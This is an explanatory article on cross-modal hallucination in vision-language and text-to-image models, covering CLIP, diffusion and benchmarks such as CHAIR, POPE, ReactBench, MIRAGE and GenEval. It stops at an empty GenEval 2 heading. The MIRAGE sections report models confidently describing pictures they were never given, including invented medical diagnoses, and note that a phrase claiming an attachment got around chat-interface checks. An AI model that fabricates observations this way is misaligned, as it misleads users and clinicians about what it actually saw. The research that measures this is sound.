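# Cross-modal hallucination: credible mismatches between images and text in generative AI

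## What is a cross-modal hallucination, and how do the systems that produce it work?

A cross-modal hallucination is generated text or imagery that contradicts or is not supported by the input from the other medium. Research deals mainly with two types of AI system. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and produce text. A VLM hallucinates when, for example, its caption mentions a dog that is not in the photograph. Text-to-image models produce an image from a written prompt, and they hallucinate when, for instance, the prompt asks for two birds and the picture has three. The faulty output is often as fluent or as finely rendered as correct output.

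"Hallucination" at first had a more positive meaning in computer vision. Around 2000, researchers used it for the plausible detail that a program adds when it enlarges a small image, as Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*. The survey defines hallucination as any inconsistency between the generated content and either the input or established knowledge of the world, which covers both image-to-text and text-to-image generation.

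### An example in five claims

Consider the prompt "a blue cup to the left of a red book". It breaks down into five atomic claims, an atomic claim being the smallest statement that someone can check on its own against an image:

1. There is a cup.
2. There is a book.
3. The cup is blue.
4. The book is red.
5. The cup is to the left of the book.

Suppose a prompt asks a text-to-image model for a steaming, glazed blue cup on an oak table, to the left of a red clothbound book. The model gets every detail right except the position, placing the cup to the right of the book. Because the shadows are consistent and the wood grain is convincing, a viewer who can't see the prompt has no reason to suspect an error. The same mismatch can occur in the other direction. If a vision-language model (VLM) is given a photograph of the cup to the right of the book and captions it "a blue cup to the left of a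 red book", the error is in the text.

If each claim is scored separately, the picture gets four out of five, or 80 per cent. But *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) labels a whole response hallucinatory if any claim in it is, and the picture fails by that rule.

### Types of error

Most cross-modal hallucinations fall into six types. The examples below still use the cup and the book, with a detail added to the scene or the prompt where needed.

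| Type | Error in a caption | Error in a generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The caption mentions a spoon, and there is none | The book is missing |
| Attribute | The caption gives the cup as green | The cup comes out red |
| Relation | The caption puts the cup on the wrong side | The book is on the left |
| Count | The caption reports two cups | The picture has two cups |
| Event | The caption has a hand lifting the cup, and the hand is at rest | The prompt asks for a hand lifting the cup, and the hand lies beside it |
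| Text inside the image | The cover reads "ATLSA", and the caption gives "ATLAS" | The prompt asks for "ATLAS", and the cover reads "ATLSA" |

The last type is less familiar than the others. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, edited a photographed sign from "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and a door label from "PULL" to "PULLa", and the VLMs they tested still answered with the original words. Archivists encounter a version of this problem in real documents. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of VLM transcription on historical Uruguayan documents, warns that relying on the patterns of ordinary language helps on clean modern pages but may become a liability on badly degraded ones.

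Researchers define the types of hallucination differently. In *HalLoc* (2025), an attribute error concerns one object ("white shelf") and a relation error concerns two ("mirror above the sink"). Chen, Min and colleagues classify wrong counts as object errors, while *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) classifies them as attribute errors, along with phrases such as "person near the door" that *HalLoc* would treat as relations. The event type comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *OmniHallu* also covers video and audio, where the order of events matters more than in a still image. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, which includes failures to refuse and deference to a misleading user. Figures for "attribute errors" in two papers may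 therefore cover different mistakes.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with the given input, and factuality is agreement with the world. Researchers use the same terms for text-only language models, as in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), and Chen, Min and colleagues extend them to images.

In one of their examples, the prompt asked for peaches and the picture shows pears. The pears look real and no fact about the world is wrong, so the picture fails only on faithfulness. Another of their pictures shows a laser beam entering glass without bending and reflecting off the surface at an impossible angle. If the prompt asked only for a laser beam and a piece of glass, the picture contains both and fails only on factuality.

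Some cases fall into both categories. When a VLM identifies a photograph of the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids, Chen, Min and colleagues classify the mistake as factual, since naming a landmark requires outside knowledge. It could also be called unfaithful, because the photograph does not show the pyramids. The two standards can also conflict. If a person asks for a picture of a dog with five legs, a picture that is faithful to the prompt will be anatomically wrong, and a model that draws four legs instead has hallucinated.

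### CLIP: matching images with text

The explanation below is based on open systems designed between 2021 and 2025. The companies behind the best-known commercial VLMs have not published their architectures, which are probably based on similar ideas.

Many open image-to-text and text-to-image systems contain one half of CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. An encoder is a neural network that turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images that they collected from the internet with their accompanying text. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words that went with each image, but this was slow, so they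 switched to the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their texts.

The measure of a match is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but this invented example uses two. The photograph of the cup and book has the vector (3, 4), and its caption has (4, 3). Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The caption "a dog on a beach" has the vector (4, −3). Its dot product with the photograph's vector is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is also 0.

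In training, a batch holds N pairs, and the computer works out the similarity of every image with every text. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768, which gives 32,768 true pairings and about 1.07 billion false ones. For image *i*, with s(i, j) as its similarity to text *j*, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text. A second loss does the same for each text over all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. Dividing by the temperature τ, which started at 0.07 and was adjusted during training, magnifies small differences. In the example, 0.96/0.07 is 13.7 and 0/0.07 is 0, so the right caption gets all but about a millionth of the probability, and the model has almost nothing to learn from that comparison.

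If we replace the dog caption with one that is harder to tell from the correct caption, "a blue cup to the *right* of a red book", at (7, 24), its similarity to the photograph is 117/125 = 0.936, and the correct caption's share drops to 58 per cent. This comparison would teach the model something about left and right. But a batch of captions from the open web seldom contains two that differ only in a word for position, so the model sees few such comparisons in training.

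### From image to text

Liu and colleagues describe most open VLMs as having three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and produces a vector for each. In LLaVA, an influential open model from 2023, this encoder is the image half of CLIP. The connector, or projector, converts the vectors into the format that the language model accepts; the first LLaVA used a single matrix of numbers for this. The language model receives the converted vectors, called "image tokens", in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question, which are words or pieces of words.

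From there on the system works like any chatbot. For position *i* in the answer, the language model computes

p(yᵢ | V, T, y₍<i₎)

that is, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image tokens V, the question T and whatever part of the answer already exists. A decoding rule picks one token. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the most probable. The system appends the token to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it produces a signal to stop.

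If a photograph shows a blue cup on the left and the model has so far written "A blue cup to the", it might assign a probability of 0.52 to "right" and 0.45 to "left". Greedy decoding then outputs "right", and the reader can't tell from the word whether its probability was 0.52 or 0.99. The wrong word becomes part of the input for every later token, so the rest of the description tends to be consistent with it.

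The formula also shows why the source of an error is hard to locate from outside the model. The picture and the statistical patterns the language model learned from text both feed into one probability distribution. If the encoder didn't preserve which object was on which side, those patterns fill the gap. They may also outweigh visual information that the encoder did preserve. The basic design has no later step that compares the finished sentence with the picture.

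### From text to image

Text-to-image models of the diffusion type learn by repairing damage. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. During training, an autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent. The program adds random noise to the latent, and a network with access to the caption has to predict what noise went in. The training loss is the squared difference between the real noise ε and the prediction:

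E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖²

Here z_t is the noisy latent at step *t*, and τ_θ(y) is the encoded caption (this τ is the text encoder and has nothing to do with CLIP's temperature). To generate a picture, the system runs the repair on noise that never had an image beneath it. *What the DAAM* (2022), a study of how Stable Diffusion uses words, gives the sequence:

1. Fill the latent grid with random noise.
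2. Encode the prompt as a series of vectors, one for each token. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder.
3. Let the network estimate the noise, remove some of it, and repeat, typically for some dozens of steps.
4. Decode the final latent into pixels.

The words act on the picture in step 3, through cross-attention. Each region of the latent yields a query vector, and each token of the prompt yields a key and a value. The network compares the region's query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes the region a blend of the values in those proportions:

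Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts the result as a linear combination of text vectors, weighted by how well they correlate with the image features. For a feel of the numbers, say one region scores 2 with "cup", 1 with "blue" and 0 with "book", leaving the other words aside. The softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Text information about cups dominates there, and over the steps the region tends to become part of a cup.

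The weights add up to 1 for each region but not for each word, so a word may not dominate any region. In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) identified this gap. When asked for a yellow bowl and a blue cat, Stable Diffusion drew the bowl but left out the cat. With another prompt, it gave a bench the yellow meant for another object. During the first half of 50 denoising steps, the researchers nudged the latent so that every subject word dominated at least one region, always working on the most neglected word. Many of the missing subjects then appeared. Since changing the attention also changed the picture, this is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that weak attention causes omissions, at least in Stable Diffusion. *AI-T2I* (2026) also tries to repair Stable Diffusion, by penalizing words whose attention scatters over the picture and pairs of words whose attention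 overlaps.

None of this guarantees the fifth claim about the cup. The rule in *Attend-and-Excite* requires a region for "cup" and one for "book", but it doesn't specify where the two objects stand, and Chefer and colleagues say their method does not cover relations between objects. The word "left" doesn't name a thing that could occupy a region, so it has to influence the image through the text encoder, which mixes information among the words of a prompt before denoising begins, and through whatever the network has learned about layouts.

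### Unified multimodal models

A unified multimodal model is trained to produce both text and images. One way to build it is to turn images into tokens. An encoder replaces each image patch with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and the model predicts text and image tokens in one sequence. Rombach and colleagues cite an early text-to-image system that learned such a joint distribution over words and image codes. Other designs keep a denoising component for images and share the rest of the network.

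A unified model can use the same learned parameters to describe a cup and to draw one, so it does not have to pass information between separately trained encoders. Sharing parameters does not by itself make the two skills consistent, because ordinary training compares each output with its own example and does not check whether the model's description of its own picture would match the prompt.

### Where the definition strains

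A single definition of hallucination is hard to apply to both captioning and image generation, because additions and omissions matter differently in each. If a VLM's caption mentions a spoon that isn't in the image, the caption is false. A text-to-image model that adds a spoon beside the cup has probably done no harm, because any picture must include details the prompt didn't specify, such as a table, the direction of the light, or which side the cup's handle is on. Omissions matter more in image generation, since a caption can leave out the wood grain, but a picture that leaves out the book in the prompt has failed.

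| | Caption of a picture | Picture from a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the input | Error | Error |
| Adds a detail | Error if the picture does not show it | Usually harmless |
| Leaves a detail out | Usually harmless | Error |

The asymmetry looks less odd if we ask in both cases whether the image makes every claim in the text true. A captioning model fails this test when it writes a claim that the image doesn't support, and an image generator fails it when its image doesn't match a claim in the prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues use this approach, taking the claims from the caption in the first case and from the prompt in the second. Yang and colleagues do the same in practice, but their formal definition is stricter. It counts *any* claim that can be extracted from the output but not derived from the input, so, read literally, it would classify every generated image as a hallucination.

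Kasaei and Rohban take the opposite view. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025), they define hallucination in text-to-image models as what the model adds unasked, and treat failures to follow the prompt as a separate problem of alignment. Their examples are a bowl of apples that also contains oranges, and "a doctor" who is consistently a man in a white coat. Their formal definition has the same defect as the strict rule of Yang and colleagues, because it counts any attribute the prompt does not imply as hallucination, and every cup must have some size. The doctor example is stronger because it describes a consistent pattern. One male doctor is a legitimate reading of the prompt, but a hundred out of a hundred reveal a prior, meaning a bias toward certain outputs that exists before the model takes the particular prompt into account. This bias can't be detected from a single picture.

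Other papers count both additions and omissions as hallucinations. *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* (2024) treats adding an object the prompt doesn't mention and leaving out one it does as the same type of error. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* concedes that an object missing from a caption could also count as a hallucination, and notes that current research gives this less emphasis. Whether an omission matters depends more on the text's purpose than on whether the text is the input or the output. For example, a parked car can be left out of a holiday caption but not out of a description that a blind pedestrian relies on at a kerb.

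## What do image-to-text systems get wrong, and how often?

Early measurements covered only objects, the easiest part of a caption to check. By 2018 researchers had large sets of photographs with lists of the objects in each, so they could count any object in a caption that was missing from the list as an error. Newer tests also cover attributes, exact counts and differences between two pictures. Benchmark designers were already leaving pictures out to find questions that a model can answer from the text alone. A 2026 study left them out to measure how often models describe a picture they never received. These studies report rates from about 3 per cent to more than 90 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

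### CHAIR: counting absent objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions, and lower is better on both:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

The program recognises the 80 kinds of object labelled in MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. It uses a list of synonyms to count "player" as "person", and a separate rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if it appears in the photograph's labels or in any of its human-written captions. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because people leave objects out of captions, and the labels cover dining tables but no other tables.

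One photograph shows a woman on the phone, with no bench. A captioning model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The bench is one of three recognised objects in the caption (person, phone, bench), so CHAIRᵢ, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, is 1/3. CHAIRₛ, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, is 1/1. A second model wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which scores 0 on both. Across both captions, CHAIRᵢ is 1/5 and CHAIRₛ is 1/2, so the hallucination rate is 20 per cent or 50 per cent, depending on the measure.

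The standard caption scores of the time compared a model's wording with captions written by people, and could fail to penalise a mention of an absent object. CIDEr, one of these scores, gave 0.87 to the caption with the bench and 0.54 to the correct one. Across the models studied, between 7.4 and 17.7 per cent of captions mentioned an absent object. Training one model to maximise CIDEr raised its share of such captions from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent.

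CHAIR became harder to interpret once VLMs started writing longer captions. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave five VLMs two instructions with almost the same meaning. The table gives CHAIRₛ, with the average caption length in brackets.

| Model | "Generate a short caption of the image" | "Provide a brief description of the given image" |
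|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 25.4% (35.8) | 76.8% (98.5) |
| LLaVA | 32.7% (64.3) | 62.7% (90.7) |
| MultiModal-GPT | 15.0% (11.6) | 36.2% (45.7) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.5% (24.7) | 31.5% (116.2) |
| InstructBLIP | 3.7% (8.5) | 3.4% (7.5) |

Longer captions contain more errors partly because they mention more objects. If every object a model mentions has a 5 per cent chance of being absent, a caption with three objects has a 14 per cent chance of containing an error, and a caption with ten objects has a 40 per cent chance. But LLaVA's CHAIRᵢ also rose, from 10.5 to 18.8 per cent, so a larger share of the objects in its longer captions were absent from the image. Researchers still use CHAIR, usually on long descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, so its scores are hard to compare with those for the one-sentence captions of 2018.

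### POPE: yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed to avoid captions altogether and ask questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways:

- **Random:** any object that the photograph doesn't contain.
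- **Popular:** the most common objects in the whole collection that this photograph lacks.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear together with the ones in the photograph. For a laid table without a fork, the question might be about a fork.

The best model, InstructBLIP, got 88.7 per cent of the random questions right, 81.4 per cent of the popular ones and 74.4 per cent of the adversarial ones. Three of the five models answered "yes" to almost everything, and LLaVA did so for 99.1 per cent of the adversarial questions. Its F1 score on those questions was 67.0, about the same as the 66.7 that a program would get by always answering "yes" without looking at the picture. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and R is recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). A program that always answers "yes" has P = 0.5 and R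 = 1, which gives 0.667.

This also weakens one of the arguments for POPE, that its scores are stable across different wordings. When Li and colleagues rephrased the question four ways, LLaVA's F1 score had a standard deviation of only 0.78, against 3.22 for CHAIRᵢ over four caption prompts. But a model that answers "yes" to every question will look stable under any wording. Their comparison of answers with captions is better evidence, since MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects and mentioned only five of them in its captions.

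POPE was still in use in September 2026, when *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) used it to test a new detector. POPE tests only whether a model can tell if an object is in an image, so a model can get a perfect score and still say that a cup is on the wrong side of a book.

### ReactBench: harder pictures

Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, argue that POPE and other early tests have become too easy for the best models. Their benchmark has 4,678 images and 50,012 questions across four tasks. For three of the tasks, an image-editing model altered real photographs and people checked the results.

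In Relational Erasure, the edit removes one of two things that usually appear together, such as the wheels under a skateboard. Counterfactual Attribute changes a familiar property, such as giving a squirrel quills instead of fur. In Alteration Tracing, the model is given a picture before and after a small edit and has to identify what changed. Dense Counting uses unedited photographs with many objects of one kind. The questions take three forms, and the table shows the models' average accuracy on each.

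| Task | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational Erasure | 61.5% | 50.4% | 22.1% |
| Counterfactual Attribute | 67.0% | 64.9% | 19.1% |
| Alteration Tracing | 58.9% | 64.7% | 27.5% |
| Dense Counting | 67.2% | 52.4% | 28.4% |

Random guessing would get half of the yes/no questions right, so the scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. The overall score gives short answers half the weight. Among 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), Qwen3VL-32B-Thinking scored highest, with 65.3 out of 100, and the older LLaVA-v1.6-7B scored lowest, with 34.5. Newer models have improved more on tracing and counting than on the first two tasks, where the best results are only slightly above 60 per cent.

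Zhou and colleagues also had a language model classify the errors by reading the reasoning that the VLMs wrote before answering. It attributed 68 per cent of the errors in Relational Erasure to inferring the missing object from the scene or an activity, and 48 per cent of those in Alteration Tracing to treating the two pictures as identical. About half of the counting errors involved a shortcut, such as assuming a regular pattern and overlooking the objects outside it. These labels may be wrong, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Writing out the reasoning raised Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct's score from 55.4 to 63.4 per cent on altered attributes but lowered it from 66.9 to 58.3 per cent on counting.

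The scores are not error rates for everyday use, because the researchers picked pictures and questions likely to cause mistakes. They also counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, even a count of 17 when there were 18 cranes. Accuracy was 23.8 per cent for exact counts and 50.9 per cent when the model only had to pick a range. Some questions offer a false choice, such as whether the area under the skateboard contains wheels or chicken wings. Models got only 31.6 per cent of these right in Relational Erasure, but a model might recognise that the space is empty and still accept the question's premise. The 13 models include no closed commercial system, so the results are weak evidence about the best-known chatbots.

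### The MIRAGE study: questions without a picture

*Mirage*, a Stanford preprint (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), tested models, including closed ones, by asking them questions about pictures without attaching any. It defines a mirage as an answer that describes the non-existent picture without any sign of doubt.

Their test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, newspapers and satellite views. A typical question is "Identify the type of tissue in this histology slide." The researchers sent the questions through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs) with no other instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

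Frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident descriptions more than 60 per cent of the time on average across the categories. A common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models. The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When three models were asked to name the celestial object in a photograph, one answered Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon.

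The behaviour was less frequent in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces. Asadi and colleagues suspect that safeguards there detect the missing file, though adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" brought the rates back to a similar level. The figure of 60 per cent therefore applies best to software that calls a model automatically, such as a hospital program that loses a scan before it reaches the model.

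To find out what the invented pictures contain, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without attaching any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The most common diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may itself suggest that something is wrong. Other models may share the bias towards disease, but this part of the study tested only Gemini 3 Pro. In the Phantom-0 examples, GPT-5 reported nothing abnormal in a non-existent chest X-ray.

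### How much of a benchmark score depends on the picture?

Asadi and colleagues next gave four models six standard benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

GPT-5.1, for instance, correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9 per cent) in MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, without images. With images it answered 76.0 per cent correctly, so its mirage score is 63 per cent (47.9 divided by 76.0). The models' mirage scores averaged between 70 and 80 per cent over the six benchmarks. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, and those for medical benchmarks were towards the top.

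The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so random guessing gets 25 per cent. If we subtract that from GPT-5.1's accuracy with and without images, its mirage score falls from 63 to 45 per cent. One of the paper's main claims is that in every case the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. After the correction, this no longer holds for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, where it gets 22.9 points from the text and 28.1 from the images. On VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes/no questions, random guessing gets 50 per cent, so a model with 75 per cent accuracy with images could reach a mirage score of 67 per cent by guessing without them.

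A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions it beat all the frontier multimodal models, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 per cent. The questions evidently contain clues to their answers. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, and the model had never seen an X-ray, so the result doesn't show that the model is better at radiology.

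### Why did accuracy fall when the model had to guess?

In another comparison, GPT-5.1 answered questions from three benchmarks without being given the images, under two conditions. In "mirage mode", the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. In "guess mode", the prompt stated that it was missing and asked for a best guess with reasons. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects, higher in guess mode for five, and equal for two.

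Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that treats its answer as a guess becomes cautious and relies on the obvious content of the question, while a model that proceeds as if it had the image also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which lends some support to this explanation and suggests that familiarity with the benchmark plays a part.

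The result matters in practice because benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess, and this method will miss some of them. The result is weak evidence for two separate modes of reasoning inside the model. The experiment used only one model. The added instruction also asked for reasons and conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which told the model to use the image, and either of these could lower accuracy. The researchers did not examine the model's internal workings, and they describe their account of the mechanism as an inference.

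Their remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. It removed 77 per cent of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, and about 75 per cent of those in each of MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent.

These figures exaggerate the problem, because B-Clean also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. Suppose every question needed the image and three models guessed independently among five options without seeing it. At least one would be right on 1 − (4/5)³, or about 49 per cent, of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of those. The models' guesses from the text are wrong on the questions that remain, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing. The paper advises against reading the new scores as absolute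 values. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, though the models that swapped places on the cleaned MMMU-Pro were only about five questions apart.

### Missing, wrong and misread pictures

CHAIR, POPE and ReactBench test how well a model describes a supplied picture, while Phantom-0 tests whether it detects that no picture was supplied. A model could therefore describe every supplied picture perfectly and still have a mirage rate of 100 per cent. The benchmark results show that a mirage can also be correct. When a picture is present, it is much harder to tell whether the answer depends on it, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats comparing answers with and without the image as only a proxy.

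Blank and mismatched pictures fall between the two cases, and the closest thing to a replication uses them. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 VLMs on questions paired with the right picture, a wrong picture from the same field, a wrong picture from another field, or a black rectangle. The paper reports mirages as a share of all questions, including those with the right picture, so its rate can't exceed 75 per cent. As a share of the blank and mismatched cases alone, the rate is 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 92 per cent for Kimi-K3 and 97 per cent for GPT-5.4, so newer models still have the problem. When the prompt also asked whether the picture matched the question, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted about 15 per cent of these pictures and GPT-5.4 about 24 per cent, so they can often detect a mismatch that they don't mention unprompted.

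The method of judging affects these numbers. The judge in that study looked only for expressions of uncertainty, so a model that was given the wrong picture and simply described it could count as having a mirage. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave their judge a caption of the picture the model had received, and did not count such answers. They found rates between 45.0 and 88.2 per cent for ten open-weight models. One of these, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had reached 98 per cent in the earlier study, on similar but not identical questions. Both studies are independent of the Stanford group, but they share several authors and so are not independent of each other.

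Ahmed and colleagues also checked the claim about benchmarks and found that at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1 per cent of their questions correctly without the picture. The accuracy gained from the picture ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across subject areas, so an average over benchmarks hides large differences. The Stanford preprint had not been peer-reviewed when the press reported on it. In Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*, Hongye Zeng, a radiology AI researcher at UCLA who took no part in the work, called for tests that measure whether a model combines image and text.

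As for the cause, Ahmed and colleagues point to training, in which every question comes with its own picture and a model never has to respond to a missing one. They prove that the best model that ignores the picture has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, V the picture, Q the question and H the entropy, or remaining uncertainty. Say the answer to some question is "yes" for nine pictures in ten, and the picture always settles it. The uncertainty without the picture is 0.47 bits, so that is all a model gains by looking. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, it would gain a full bit.

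They then trained the ten models to decline questions paired with blank or wrong pictures. The mirage rate fell to between 2.9 and 18.1 per cent, while general training in refusing questions did not have this effect. This fits their explanation, although training can suppress a behaviour whatever caused it. Their training also led one model to wrongly decline questions about valid pictures, at rates from 3.5 to 25 per cent across four training runs.

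## What do text-to-image systems get wrong, and how often?

Current text-to-image models mostly make errors of composition. A model that can draw a dog and a cat and use the colour brown may still fail to combine them as the prompt specifies. As with captions, measured error rates depend heavily on the test. The highest scores for image models range from about 97 per cent on simple prompts to about 24 per cent on prompts that researchers chose for their difficulty.

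### Five ways to fail a prompt

Four of the five errors appeared in the example of the cup and the book: a missing object, a wrong attribute, a wrong count and a wrong relation. Attributes can also swap places, because the model ties words to regions of the picture only loosely. Asked for two brown dogs and a black cat, it may draw black dogs and a brown cat. The fifth error is ignored negation, such as drawing a ball on the grass when the prompt asks for no ball, and it is the hardest of the five to measure. GenEval and GenEval 2, the tests described below, build their prompts from objects, attributes, counts and relations, and none of those prompts rules something out. Automatic scoring can't easily measure ignored negation either. *DynEval* (2026), which presents a new scoring model for generated images, reports that an existing one, EvalMuse, has trouble with both negation and counting.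 A failure rate from such a scorer would reflect the scorer's mistakes as well as the image model's.

### GenEval and human judgement

GenEval, released in 2023, became one of the most widely used tests of basic composition. Its 553 short prompts fall into six groups: one object, two objects, colours, counts from two to four, positions, and different colours for two objects. A program scores the pictures using an object detector, which draws a box around each object it recognises, and CLIP, which classifies each object's colour. The program uses the boxes' coordinates to check whether one object is above or beside another.

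When the test was new, the program agreed with human annotators on 83 per cent of images, nearly as often as pairs of annotators agreed with each other (88 per cent), according to *GenEval* (2023). Kamath, Chang and colleagues checked the program again in *GenEval 2* (2025). They collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight models, three for each picture. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model drew correctly. For the last column, a language model first added detail to the prompts, as many commercial systems do.

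| Model | GenEval's program | People | People, expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

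The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is 17.7 points, at a time when papers often claimed progress based on gains of two or three points. The program also misranked the models, placing Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel when people ranked it first.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in the pictures. The detector was trained on MSCOCO photographs, where dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. It recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one generated by Bagel a bench. Some of the rules were also faulty from the start. For example, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table is likely to fail because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

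However, much of the gap would have opened up even if the program had stayed exactly as accurate as it was in 2023. Assume that it misjudges 17 per cent of correct pictures and 17 per cent of incorrect ones. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out:

0.425 × 0.83 + 0.575 × 0.17 = 0.451

That is close to the 44.8 per cent in the table. Gemini makes few mistakes, so the program has few wrong pictures to accept and many correct ones to reject:

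0.931 × 0.83 + 0.069 × 0.17 = 0.784

This is already 15 points below the human score. On this assumption, the unfamiliar look of newer pictures would explain only the remaining three points of Gemini's gap, and for Qwen-Image the program did slightly better than the formula predicts. Under either explanation, GenEval's scores are a poor guide to current models, most of which score near the top of the scale.

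A smaller check in *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method of steering image models during generation, gave a similar result. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the method's pictures that GenEval had rejected and accepted 190 (84 per cent). No people took part in this audit. It also left out the pictures that GenEval had passed, so it could not find any that GenEval had wrongly accepted.

The last column of the table shows that expanding the prompts raised the human score of FLUX.1-dev from 73.1 to 95.3 per cent with no change to the image model. Many failures on short prompts evidently depend on how the prompt describes the scene, since the model can draw the missing content when given a fuller description.

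### GenEval 2: up to ten details at once

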